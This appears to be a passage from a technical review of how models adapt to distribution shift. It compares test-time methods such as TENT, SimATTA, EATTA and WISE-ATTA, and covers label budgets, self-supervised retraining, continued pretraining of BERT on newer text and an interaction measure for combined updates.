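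The second stage of the new method did better, adding 2.5 points to the first. For Office-Home, we can roughly compare all four conditions. TSD alone gains 1.3 points over the source model, the labelled stage alone gains 6.6, and both stages together gain 9.1, which is 1.2 more than the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence that the updates reinforce each other, because TSD is a different method from the second stage. The second stage can't be tested without labels, since its prototypes come from them.

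On PACS, by contrast, an unlabelled update helped more than 35 to 112 labels did. TSD gains 4.9 points without labels, while the best of five few-shot transfer methods, which learn only from the labelled set, gains 4.3 points and reaches 88.8%. The full method gains 6.9 points, less than the sum of those two gains, so the benefits overlap.

Unlabelled data can also match labels when there is more time to use it. F-mix, which trains offline on the entire unlabelled target set, scored 77.4% on Office-Home and 51.0% on DomainNet, against 76.5% and 51.6% for the few-shot method. It needs all the target images in advance, so it can't adapt to a stream as it arrives. A handful of labels can easily outperform an online entropy update. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single labelled image per class, with no unlabelled update, beat TENT on Office-Home.

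### SimATTA: requesting labels from the stream

Labels collected before deployment cannot cover a shift that nobody foresaw. SimATTA, the algorithm that Gui and colleagues proposed along with active test-time adaptation, requests labels during the stream. It keeps two growing stores of images, one with true labels and one with pseudo-labels, and processes each batch as follows:

1. The current model predicts the class of every image.
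2. A frozen copy of the source model finds the images on which its own entropy is very low. Its predictions become their pseudo-labels, and these images join the pseudo-labelled store.
3. Images on which the current model's entropy is high become candidates for labelling.
4. A clustering step groups the candidates by their features and requests a label for one image from each new group.
5. The model trains on both stores with cross-entropy, usually weighting each store by its share of the stored images.

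The clustering step avoids requesting several labels for similar images. Each labelled image, called an anchor, has a weight equal to the number of images it represents. Suppose the store holds one anchor, a painting with weight 30, and the next batch contains 12 similar paintings and 8 cartoons that are difficult for the model. If the algorithm forms two groups, the paintings join the existing anchor, whose weight rises to 42, and need no new label. The cartoons have no anchor, so the algorithm requests a label for the one nearest the centre of their group and gives it weight 8. The number of groups rises with each batch, but the number without an existing anchor depends on how much the stream changes, so Gui and colleagues report budgets as upper limits.

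Unlike TENT, SimATTA uses unlabelled images to help preserve what the model already knew. It trains on images that the source model classifies confidently, because these tend to resemble the source data, and Gui and colleagues support this design with bounds on the error. The pseudo-labels come from a frozen model, so errors do not compound as they do in TENT. However, a confident wrong prediction stays in the store, and the adapting model trains on it repeatedly.

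The PACS stream, with the photographs as source data, contains about 8,300 images. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each style as it arrived.

| | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.4 | 28.0 | 42.9 |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | 68.1 | 64.9 | 54.6 |
| TENT | 67.3 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| EATA | 67.0 | 64.7 | 50.3 |
| SimATTA, fewer than 300 labels | 76.9 | 70.9 | 75.4 |
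| SimATTA, up to 500 labels | 77.9 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

SimATTA's advantage over the best label-free result in the table is largest on the sketches, at about 21 points. By then the label-free methods have already processed two other styles, and TENT is barely ahead of the source model. Raising the label budget from 300 to 500 helped mainly on the cartoons. When Gui and colleagues shuffled the three styles together and divided the stream into four parts, TENT's accuracy fell from 56.4% on the first part to 48.6% on the last, while SimATTA's rose from 69.5% to 82.2% with fewer than 300 labels.

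VLCS is harder for label-free methods. The source model, trained on one of the four collections, scored 33.6%, 41.1% and 49.1% on the other three. On the second of these, recomputing the normalisation statistics lowered the score from 41.1% to 33.3%, and TENT reached only 34.4%. SimATTA beat every label-free method on VLCS as well.

These results compare no update, unlabelled updates alone, and unlabelled updates combined with labels. The closest comparison to labels alone is a set of baselines that choose 300 images from the whole target set in advance and train on their labels. On PACS, choosing the images at random gave an average accuracy of 82.1% over the three target styles at the end of training, compared with 83.8% for SimATTA and 43.4% for the source model. On VLCS, 300 random labels gave accuracies of 66.7%, 70.7% and 72.1% on the three target collections. So the labels alone produce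 most of the improvement, although these baselines could choose from the complete target set and SimATTA saw each batch only once.

Gui and colleagues also gave each label-free method labels for 4,500 randomly chosen images. They tested on a stream of 14 corruptions from Tiny-ImageNet-C, a smaller relative of ImageNet-C with 200 classes. SimATTA used about 4,000 labels and averaged 28.9% accuracy, compared with 12.2% for TENT, 8.3% for EATA and 8.2% for CoTTA. With ten gradient steps per batch instead of one, TENT fell to 0.5%, the same as random guessing.

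The gap is large, but it can't be attributed to choosing better labels alone, because SimATTA also stores its labelled images, keeps training on them, and takes ten steps per batch. A fair test would give TENT the same stored labelled images. The experiment tested only the combination, so we can't tell how much the labels and the unlabelled updates each contributed.

### Random labels and an entropy term

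Wang and Ding's baseline is a simpler combination. It stores no images and combines cross-entropy and entropy losses without special weights. With one random label per batch of 64 on continual ImageNet-C, it did worse than ETA, which uses no labels.

The table gives the percentage error of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation as the number of labels varies, to show how many it takes to catch up. ImageNet-C follows the continual protocol, and the other two datasets each contain a single shift.

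| Random labels | Share of images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per five batches | 0.3% | 61.2 | 57.2 | 68.5 |
| One per three batches | 0.5% | 60.9 | 57.0 | 67.7 |
| One per batch | 1.6% | 60.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Three per batch | 4.7% | 54.8 | 52.4 | 65.9 |
| Five per batch | 7.8% | 52.9 | 51.9 | 65.6 |
| TENT, no labels | 0 | 70.9 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| ETA, no labels | 0 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

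On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the baseline needs three labels per batch to outperform ETA. On the sketches of ImageNet-K, five labels per batch are still not enough. A naive mixture can therefore do worse than a careful unlabelled method even with labels for almost 8% of the stream.

In the first row, much of the baseline's advantage over TENT on ImageNet-C also seems to have little to do with labels. With one label per 320 images, the baseline's error is already 9.7 points below TENT's, and using five times as many labels lowers it by only another 0.6. The baseline's confidence filter, which TENT lacks, probably explains most of the 9.7 points, but confirming this would require running the baseline without labels.

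Going from one label per batch to three cuts the error by 5.8 points. Wang and Ding observed that a single labelled image produces a much larger gradient than the confident unlabelled images, so the model overfits to it. Three labels spread that gradient over more examples. With the two losses reweighted to correct this imbalance, one random label per batch gives an error of 54.7%, as good as three labels in the plain mixture. This is 2.2 points lower than ETA's error, so random labels contain useful information that the plain mixture doesn't use well. EATTA, the full method, also chooses which image to label and reaches an error of 53.8%.

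EATTA's lead over ETA depends on the protocol. Under the reset protocol, EATTA's error with one label per batch is 52.4%, slightly worse than ETA's 52.0% with no labels. The plain baseline's error is 56.1%, less than one percentage point lower than TENT's.

How the plain baseline compares with ETA also depends on the network. Wang and Ding repeated the comparison on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and on a vision transformer. These are the error rates on ImageNet-C, in per cent, again with one random label per batch.

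| Network | Protocol | Source model | ETA | Random labels and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | Continual | 82.0 | 56.9 | 60.6 |
| | Reset | 82.0 | 52.0 | 56.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | Continual | 69.4 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| | Reset | 69.4 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| Vision transformer | Continual | 60.2 | 48.6 | 44.9 |
| | Reset | 60.2 | 43.7 | 44.7 |

Under the continual protocol, the labelled mixture beats ETA by 8.2 points on the group-normalised network and by 3.7 on the transformer. Without resets, ETA does worse on all three networks, while the mixture does better on the group-normalised network and about equally well on the transformer. We would expect this if occasional true labels stop errors from accumulating, and it suggests that labels help more in a long stream than in a short one. The batch-normalised network is an exception, and the reason is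 not clear from the experiments.

Results on PACS are similarly mixed. Under the continual protocol, starting from photographs, the baseline with one random label per batch scored 69.6% accuracy and ETA scored 69.5%. The scores were 78.7% and 80.8% starting from paintings, and 74.2% and 78.2% starting from cartoons. Wang and Ding's ETA figures for the order that starts from sketches are identical to those for the photograph order, which is almost certainly a copying error.

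Neither kind of update helps much under some shifts. On ImageNet-A, a set of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, the batch-normalised network misclassifies 100% of the images before adaptation and 97.6% with five random labels per batch.

The labels in all these tests were correct. When Wang and Ding used labels from a larger vision transformer instead, the baseline's continual error on ImageNet-C rose from 60.6% to 64.4%, and EATTA's rose from 53.8% to 58.0%. With one such label per batch, EATTA performed worse than ETA did with no labels.

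### Fewer labels than batches

The most recent head-to-head comparison is in *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026). The method labels at most one image per batch and skips many batches, using label-free signals to choose both the batch and the image. It combines cross-entropy on the labelled image with entropy minimisation. On ImageNet-C under the continual protocol, its error with one label in every batch was 53.3%, compared with 54.6% for EATTA, 54.8% for SimATTA with three labels per batch, and 56.9% for ETA.

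Differences this small need some caution. Huzaifa and colleagues measured 54.6% for EATTA, but Wang and Ding had reported 53.8%. Using Wang and Ding's figure would cut WISE-ATTA's lead from 1.3 points to 0.5.

Huzaifa and colleagues also varied the share of batches that receive a label, starting from zero, where the same method uses only unlabelled updates. Labelling one image in every fifth batch cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 58.0% to 53.9%, using about 94 labels for 30,000 images. On ImageNet-K, it cut a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%, using about 156 labels. The gains then level off, and labelling 60% of the batches does almost as well as labelling all of them.

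However, the zero-label version is a weak starting point. With no labels, ETA reached 54.0% on ImageNet-R and 59.4% on ImageNet-K in the same experiments and on the same two networks. So the first hundred or so labels raised a simple entropy method to the level of a better label-free one. Adding those labels to ETA would show whether they help as much when a method already filters its inputs well.

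Huzaifa and colleagues also tested how much the unlabelled updates contribute. They labelled one batch in five and stopped updating the model on the other four. The average error over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-K, on two networks, rose from 55.7% to 55.8%. When the labelled batches were evenly spaced or randomly chosen, it rose by 0.2 and 0.4 points respectively. The entropy updates on the unlabelled batches therefore added almost nothing once the model had a few labels.

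This is close to a labelled-only condition, but the selected batches still used the entropy loss along with the label. The result covers only streams with a single shift. If the data kept changing, unlabelled updates might matter more, because the model would have to adapt between labels.

### Brain signals

Brain-computer interfaces face a similar problem outside image classification. Electrodes in the brain record neural activity, which a decoder turns into movement or text. The electrodes shift and the tissue around them changes, so a decoder may work badly a few days after training. Labelling means asking the user to attempt specific movements, which interrupts normal use. *Few-shot Algorithms for Consistent Neural Decoding (FALCON) Benchmark* (Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test built from five collections of recordings, including monkey finger movements and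 human handwriting.

FALCON gives each team complete data from some recording sessions and only a small calibration sample from later ones. The decoder then predicts behaviour step by step on hidden data. Methods fall into four categories:

- Zero-shot decoders use nothing from the new session.
- Few-shot unsupervised decoders use only the brain signals from the calibration sample.
- Few-shot supervised decoders also use the recorded behaviour, which serves as the label.
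- Test-time adaptive decoders update during evaluation without labels, usually on behaviour that they infer themselves.

The first three categories are no update, updates using only unlabelled data, and updates using labels. The categories do not distinguish between using true labels alone and combining them with further unlabelled updates, so the benchmark does not isolate the benefit of the combination.

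The drift here includes a form of concept shift, because the same activity on one electrode can later correspond to a different movement. Unlabelled methods may still work because the relationship between the joint pattern across many neurons and behaviour stays stable for months or years. Karpowicz and colleagues warn that a change in the user's posture or strategy could break that relationship.

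Supervised methods were expected to perform best because they have the most information. *SPINT* (2025) reports an exception on three of the movement tasks. Its decoder uses a small unlabelled sample from each new session and makes no gradient updates, yet it beat both the few-shot supervised and the unsupervised baselines. The decoders have different architectures, so a better network may explain the result. *NeuroLens* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison on the monkey finger task by running one network under several conditions. Its unsupervised version only rescales each electrode's signal using the signal's mean and standard deviation in that session, much as TENT recomputes μ and σ, while its supervised version trains by gradient descent.

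The closest test of the combination is a much older paper, *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders* (2012), which compared four ways of updating a decoder for a simulated user moving a cursor: an unsupervised loss, an error signal, the two together, and full supervision. The error signal indicates with 80% reliability that the decoder has gone wrong, but it carries less information than a label because it does not give the intended movement. The error signal alone beat the unsupervised loss alone, and combining them gave a significantly lower cumulative error than either one, both early in learning and after the decoders had settled.

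## Does self-supervised retraining make a few labels go further?

When Huzaifa and colleagues labelled one image in every fifth batch, entropy updates on the other batches added almost nothing. Entropy minimisation reinforces the classes a model already predicts, and labels correct those same predictions, so entropy updates may add little once labels are available. A self-supervised objective instead changes the model's features. A few hundred labels may be enough to refit a classifier head, but they are far too few to relearn the features. If unlabelled target data could repair the features, the labels would only be needed to refit the head.

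Test-time training already repairs features through self-supervision, using a rotation-prediction task, but it uses no labels after deployment. Other methods add a labelled stage, though many take the labels from the source data. Experiments with source labels show how to use unlabelled target data well, but they don't measure how much a small labelled target sample helps.

### Contrastive pretraining, then self-training

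A contrastive loss can also train a network without labels. It makes the features of two altered copies of an image more similar and those of different images less similar. The network learns to ignore alterations such as cropping or changed colours and keep whatever distinguishes one image from another. It needs labels only afterwards, to train a classifier head.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, followed this with self-training, which is repeated pseudo-labelling. Their procedure has three stages:

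1. SwAV, a contrastive method that compares the clusters into which images fall, trains a network from scratch on unlabelled source and target images together.
2. The network learns to classify from the labelled source images.
3. FixMatch, a self-training method, predicts the class of a lightly altered copy of each target image. If the prediction is confident, FixMatch trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. Training on the source labels continues alongside.

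The procedure uses no target labels. It needs the unlabelled target images in advance, so it cannot be used on a live stream.

The table gives accuracy on target images in per cent. The first four datasets regroup ImageNet classes so that the target contains different subtypes of each class from the source. FMoW consists of satellite images, VisDA has synthetic source images and real target images, and CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

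| | Source labels only | Self-training | Contrastive pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Nonliving26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Entity13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Entity30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| FMoW | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VisDA | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Office-Home | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
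| Average | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

The combination outperforms the better single method on every dataset. Garg and colleagues report a lead of 3 to 8 points, although it is only 1.8 on CINIC-10.

The benefits of self-training and contrastive pretraining partly overlap on most of the datasets. On average, self-training alone adds 8.1 points to the source-only model and contrastive pretraining alone adds 13.5. Together they add 18.7, less than the 21.6-point sum of their separate gains. The exceptions are FMoW and Office-Home, where self-training adds 0.3 and 1.0 points alone but 3.5 and 4.5 after contrastive pretraining.

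Unlabelled target images matter in the contrastive stage as well as in self-training. When the contrastive stage used only source images, adding self-training brought the average only to about the level of contrastive pretraining alone.

Garg and colleagues also ran the experiment without any shift, keeping 10% of the source labels and drawing the unlabelled images from the same distribution. Contrastive pretraining followed by labelled training averaged 79.3%, and self-training raised that to 80.1%. Some datasets left little room for improvement, but self-training added only 1.4 points to FMoW's 43.1% and 0.2 points to Office-Home's 49.7%. A team that has labelled a sample of its drifted data is in a similar position, because its labelled and unlabelled data come from one distribution. Self-training would probably add little for such a team after contrastive pretraining.

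All the networks started from random weights, which isolates the effect of contrastive pretraining but makes some of them weak. The 27.1% on Office-Home is far below the 67.4% that Luo and colleagues' source model reached on the same dataset, although the two tests differ in other ways. A model that starts with good features may gain less from this pretraining.

### A model in which self-training fails by itself

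Garg and colleagues explain the result with a small mathematical model, which we can describe in terms of vehicles. A classifier must tell buses (y = 1) from lorries (y = −1), and each image supplies two kinds of measurement:

- Shape has the value γy along one direction, plus noise in other directions. It is equally reliable in the source and the target.
- Colour consists of 20 numbers. In the source city every bus is red and every lorry white, so each number equals y exactly. In the target city vehicles come in any colour, so each number is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

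A classifier trained on the source labels weights each measurement by the strength of its signal, which gives γ for shape and 1 for each colour number. Garg and colleagues use γ = 0.5 and σ = 1 as their example, so the score of a target image is

0.5 × 0.5y + (the sum of 20 random numbers) = 0.25y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so the true class barely affects the score and the classifier is right about 52% of the time.

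Self-training cannot fix this classifier because its pseudo-labels are the signs of these scores, which depend almost entirely on colour. Training on them increases the weight on colour relative to shape. Garg and colleagues prove that self-training ends near 50% accuracy if γ is below σ/2 and σ is at least 1. If γ is at least σ, most pseudo-labels are right from the start, and self-training removes the reliance on colour and reaches almost perfect accuracy. Their example is on the edge of the region where self-training fails, and in simulation self-training did slightly worse than no adaptation.

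Contrastive pretraining alone does better but only partly removes the classifier's reliance on colour. In the model, it alters an image by multiplying every measurement by a separate random number between 0 and 1. It then looks for features that agree across two altered copies, under a constraint that stops all the features from collapsing to the same value. Garg and colleagues prove that if the target colours vary enough, these features magnify shape relative to colour, because the alterations add more noise to random colours. But the head still learns from source images, where colour predicts the class perfectly, so it continues to use colour.

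Self-training after contrastive pretraining gives near-perfect accuracy. The magnified shape signal makes enough of the first pseudo-labels correct for self-training to move the weight from colour to shape. The results on FMoW and Office-Home fit this account, since self-training barely helped there until it started from a contrastively pretrained model.

The proofs assume linear features, unlimited unlabelled data, and a shift that changes neither the class frequencies nor the correct labels. Garg and colleagues also tried deep networks on the same artificial data. When self-training could update every layer, accuracy sometimes fell more than 10 points below that of contrastive pretraining alone, because the network fitted confident but wrong pseudo-labels. Heavily altering the images, as FixMatch does, helped prevent this.

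### Better features or a better head

To find out which part of the real networks had improved, Garg and colleagues froze each representation and trained new linear heads on it. The accuracy of a head trained on target labels is roughly the best a linear head can reach with those features. Contrastive pretraining raised this accuracy by about 14 points on average across the datasets. Self-training barely changed it, but brought the accuracy of heads trained on source labels closer to it.

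Self-training after contrastive pretraining mainly corrects the head, which target labels can also do. Contrastive pretraining improves the features, which a few labels can't do on their own. Combining contrastive pretraining with a few target labels would therefore make sense, but the experiment used target labels to measure an upper bound on performance and did not test how many labels it takes to get near it.

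### Adapting the features before pseudo-labelling

Self-training depends on good pseudo-labels, and a model fitted to one distribution labels data from another badly. *Generalized Semi-Supervised Learning via Self-Supervised Feature Adaptation* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) covers the case of a few labelled images from one distribution and many unlabelled images that come partly or wholly from others. Its method uses a self-supervised step to improve each batch of pseudo-labels before training on them.

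Their method, SSFA, uses the Y-shaped network from test-time training. Each training step works as follows:

1. The method takes one gradient step on the rotation loss for a batch of unlabelled images, changing only the shared layers.
2. The adapted network predicts a class for each image, and the method keeps the confident predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. The method discards the adapted layers.
4. The original network trains on the labelled images, the pseudo-labels and the rotation task together.

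The adapted layers are used only to produce the pseudo-labels. Liang and colleagues say one adaptation step is enough, because longer adaptation takes more computation and can pull the features away from the classification task.

The main test uses CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The labelled images are clean and, in the version below, each unlabelled image has one of ten kinds of corruption. The table gives percentage accuracy on new images with the same ten kinds of corruption.

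| Labelled clean images | Labels only | FixMatch | FixMatch with SSFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 22.2 |
| 4,000 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 52.5 |
| 10,000 | 20.8 | 33.0 | 57.8 |

SSFA with 4,000 labels beat FixMatch with 10,000 by almost 20 points, so the self-supervised step does make labels go further here. When labels were scarce, FixMatch alone did worse than training without the unlabelled images. With 400 labels, SSFA also raised accuracy from 15.7% to 25.7% on clean images and from 8.5% to 22.5% on five corruptions missing from the training data.

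An ablation compared ways of adapting the shared layers. The rotation task gave the largest improvement, but a contrastive loss and entropy minimisation also helped.

The gains were smaller on datasets where the shift is in style and the network was pretrained on ImageNet. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects from three sources, SSFA beat training on labels alone by 0.2 to 8.9 points on the unlabelled distribution. On Office-Home the margin was 2.5 to 6.4 points.

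The Office-31 experiments also included a control in which the network learnt the rotation task during training but did not adapt before pseudo-labelling. On one pair of sources, labels alone gave 57.1% on the unlabelled distribution, FixMatch gave 46.9%, the control 53.1% and SSFA 61.7%. Here, adding a self-supervised loss beat labels alone only when the network also adapted before pseudo-labelling.

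Accuracy also depends on how many layers the two tasks share. On one Office-Home split, it was 39.0% when the tasks shared three of the feature extractor's four blocks, but only 2.4% when the rotation task could change the whole extractor. The features had adapted to predicting angles at the expense of distinguishing the classes.

### Continued pretraining on newer text

Language researchers tried a related idea some years ago. A masked language model learns by predicting hidden words, a self-supervised objective. When language changes, researchers can continue this pretraining on newer documents and then fine-tune on labelled ones.

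Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, tested this on BERT, an early pretrained language model. They used Reddit comments from March 2017 to February 2020. For each of the 36 months, they gathered a million unlabelled comments from two news forums and 25,000 labelled comments from five political forums. The task was to predict which of the five forums a comment came from, so guessing would score about 20 on macro-F1.

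Pseudo-perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, and lower scores are better. A model that chose evenly among eight words would score 8. Pretraining on a million news comments drawn from all months cut the score from 19.5 to 8.4. Using comments from the same month as the test lowered it by a further 1% on average. The table shows how the extra pretraining changed macro-F1 on the labelled task.

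| Comments for pretraining | Labelled comments from | 2,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All months | 35.95 | 43.21 |
| All months | All months | 39.11 | 43.84 |
| Same month as test | All months | 39.01 | 43.81 |
| None | Same month as test | 37.59 | 45.41 |
| All months | Same month as test | 40.19 | 46.02 |
| Same month as test | Same month as test | 40.38 | 46.12 |

Pretraining on Reddit comments helped the final task. Using comments from the right month lowered the pretraining loss, so the unlabelled step did adapt to drift over time, but the choice of month made no clear difference to the final task.

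Most of the gain in word prediction came from nouns, and proper nouns alone accounted for 37% of it. The model had learnt names in the news, such as Brett Kavanaugh, who was appointed to the US Supreme Court in autumn 2018. All five forums discussed him, so his name was little help in telling them apart. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect continued pretraining to help more when new words are specific to one class, or when the data span decades.

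This experiment tests pretraining and right-month labels separately, together, and against a baseline with neither, as a clean test requires. With 2,000 labels, pretraining on comments from all months adds 3.2 points, labels from the right month add 1.6, and both together add 4.2, slightly less than the sum. With 20,000 labels, the gains are 0.6, 2.2 and 2.8, so the combined gain equals the sum. Unlabelled text therefore helps more when labels are few, and labels from the right month help more when there are many. However, the baseline's labels come from every month, including months after the test. A model trained only on old labels would probably have gained more from new ones.

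Röttger and Pierrehumbert also tested a wider range of data sizes, with all the months mixed together. With 1,000 labels, pretraining on ten million comments raised the score from 34.2 to 38.7, which took nearly 5,000 labels to match without pretraining. With 320,000 labels, the same pretraining added only 0.6 points. Self-supervised retraining can therefore make a small labelled sample as useful as one several times larger, but here it corrected a lasting difference between Reddit and the books and encyclopaedia articles BERT learnt from, not drift from month to month.

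In the other early study, *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) used human labels from an old period and unlabelled text from a newer one. Performance dropped drastically when they continued pretraining on the new text and then fine-tuned on the old labels, and they suspected they had too little new text. They then fine-tuned on the old labels both before and after the extra pretraining. The table compares this method with pseudo-labelling the new text and with training on new human labels, giving the average change in F1 relative to a model trained on the oldest period.

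| Model | Update | Names in tweets | Sentiment of reviews | Topic of news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | New human labels | +1.1 | +4.7 | +9.4 |
| BERT | Pretraining on newer text | +0.8 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| BERT | Pseudo-labels | +2.3 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| RoBERTa | New human labels | +1.4 | +2.5 | +5.8 |
| RoBERTa | Pretraining on newer text | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| RoBERTa | Pseudo-labels | +1.8 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

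Pretraining on newer text helped BERT on two tasks but made RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind, worse on two. Pseudo-labelling helped in every case. On the names task it worked better than new human labels, but the comparison is uneven because the pseudo-labelled model also trained on the old human labels, while the other model trained only on the new ones. Training on both old and new human labels worked better than pseudo-labelling.

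The models' original pretraining did protect them against drift. On news topics, a network without pretraining fell from 59.7 in the earliest test period to 48.0 in the latest, while RoBERTa fell from 84.2 to 78.2. Retraining RoBERTa on recent labels raised its score to 86.6.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer work confirms the drift on a much larger scale. *TiC-LM* (2025) assembled a test from 114 monthly snapshots of the web, with 2.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), where earlier studies usually covered at most ten time steps. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that performance declines smoothly as the gap between training and test text grows. The decline is larger when a model trained on past text is applied to future text, as always happens in deployment, than the other way round. Röttger and Pierrehumbert found the same asymmetry earlier in BERT.

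Pretraining does not remove the problem in other kinds of data either. *SEROA* (2026) tested three pretrained models that identify online services from encrypted network traffic. All three scored above 90% macro-F1 when the researchers mixed old and new traffic at random, but only about 75% when the test traffic came after the training traffic.

The evidence on whether newer unlabelled text can replace newer labels is still discouraging. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which continued pretraining recovered only a fraction of what fine-tuning on the target period achieved. More recent papers mostly use continued pretraining to update the facts a model knows. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tracks Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026, and warns that methods which update those facts can damage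 the model's knowledge of facts that stayed the same.

Pretraining on relevant subject matter can also hurt performance once labelled updates begin. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) fine-tuned language models on labelled Ukrainian court decisions from three successive periods: before the war, during its hybrid phase and after the full-scale invasion. General multilingual models kept their performance on the earliest decisions, but a large model with extra pretraining on legal text lost 5.6 points on them. The paper concludes that this model's features were less useful for distinguishing outcomes and more fragile. The legal pretraining did not use newer decisions, so this is evidence about specialised pretraining in general.

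An alternative is to freeze the encoder, so that new labels only have to update the head. *Drift Happens* (2026) compared network designs on images and text over time and found that frozen pretrained encoders lost some accuracy on data from the training period but were more stable afterwards. Methods that adapt text models during deployment, such as *CTTA-T*, update the network using a teacher's predictions, without labels or a self-supervised objective. According to *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026), most existing approaches to drift over time update the model once or in separate stages, as if periods had clear boundaries.

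### Segmentation with a few thousand images

*Enhancing Semantic Segmentation with Continual Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (Ebouky, Chhatkuli et al., 2026) is the clearest recent test on images. It studies semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The paper starts with a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet by self-supervision, continues that training on the unlabelled images of a new dataset, and then fine-tunes the model on the pixel labels.

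Because the new datasets are small, the researchers froze the original network and trained only adapters, which are small added layers. Their objective, GLARE, trains a student network to match the features of a teacher network, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, at the level of the whole image, a region, and a single patch. GLARE blurs 30% of the patches the student receives and trains it to produce the features the teacher computes from the sharp versions.

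The table gives the mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between a class's predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The middle row shows results for continued training with UDI, the objective used to train the original network.

| | ADE20k (scenes) | Pascal Context (scenes) | Cityscapes (streets) | LoveDA (satellite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled training images | 20,210 | 4,998 | 2,975 | 2,522 |
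| Labels only | 41.2 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 50.9 |
| Continued UDI, then labels | 41.1 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 51.1 |
| GLARE, then labels | 41.6 | 49.3 | 75.3 | 51.5 |

GLARE gains between 0.2 and 0.6 points, which is small but larger than the spread between repeated runs. The gains may be small partly because every image used for self-supervised training also had a label for fine-tuning. The test therefore limits the total number of images but does not make labels scarcer than unlabelled images, the condition under which Röttger and Pierrehumbert found the largest benefit.

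Continued self-supervised training is also easy to get wrong. When Ebouky and colleagues started from DINO and continued with DINO's own objective on the satellite images, the final score fell from 50.3 to 28.4. GLARE scored 12.7 when it updated the whole network instead of using adapters. Hiding patches instead of blurring them, the more common method, did no better than skipping the continued training. Ebouky and colleagues suspect that the extra training could do harm with even fewer satellite images, which look very different from ImageNet.

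The gain was larger in one classification test, on a fifth of a chest X-ray collection, where continued training raised accuracy from 60.7% to 69.2%. The original DINO features suited X-rays poorly, since a network trained from random weights scored higher, at 62.5%, so there was more room for improvement. On about 800 images of skin lesions, the gain was 1.1 points.

### Which designs used labels from the drifted data

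| Study | Self-supervised step | Labels for the final task | From the drifted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Contrastive pretraining on source and target images | All from the source | No |
| Liang and colleagues | One rotation step before each pseudo-label | Clean images, or images from one style or source | No |
| Agarwal and Nenkova | Hidden-word prediction on newer text | From the older period | No, except in a separate comparison |
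| Röttger and Pierrehumbert | Hidden-word prediction on news comments | From the test month, or from all months | Yes |
| Ebouky and colleagues | GLARE on the new dataset | From the new dataset | Yes |

The largest gains in the table come from experiments with no labels from the drifted data, where the model could adapt only by using unlabelled data. When labels came from the drifted data, the self-supervised step added at most a few points in most tests, and less as the number of labels increased.

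The two designs with target labels used more of them than the test-time methods do. Röttger and Pierrehumbert had at least 1,000 labelled comments, and Ebouky and colleagues labelled every image in their training sets, whereas SimATTA used fewer than 300 labels on PACS. Both designs also retrained offline, with all the new data already available. Kaizen, a 2024 method, instead runs self-supervised training and labelled fine-tuning together as new data arrive.

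## Why would the two reinforce each other, and when can they not?

Retraining on unlabelled target data helped most when target labels were few or missing, and two explanations fit that pattern. Unlabelled data may provide a benefit that labels cannot, so the two updates reinforce each other. Or it may provide the same benefit as labels, so each update reduces the gain from the other. To tell these apart, we need a measure of reinforcement.

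### Interaction

The interaction is the gain from using both updates minus the two separate gains, with every gain measured against no update:

interaction = (both − none) − (unlabelled only − none) − (labelled only − none)

Suppose a source model classifies 600 of 1,000 target images correctly. An unlabelled update corrects 150 of its 400 mistakes and a labelled update corrects 200, with 100 images corrected by both. Using the two updates together corrects all 250 images that either corrects alone, plus 30 more. Accuracy is then 60% with no update, 75% with unlabelled data, 80% with labels and 88% with both. The interaction is 28 − 15 − 20 = −7 points.

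The interaction of −7 points is the 3 points that only the combination gains, minus the 10 points that either update could gain alone. The interaction is positive only if the images that need both updates outnumber the images that either one could correct alone.

Whether the two updates reinforce each other or overlap can depend on the scale. In the same example, the unlabelled update removes three-eighths of the errors and the labelled update removes half. If each removed the same share of whatever errors remained, using both would cut the error from 40% to 12.5%. The actual error is 12%, so the updates reinforce each other very slightly on a proportional scale but overlap when measured in percentage points.

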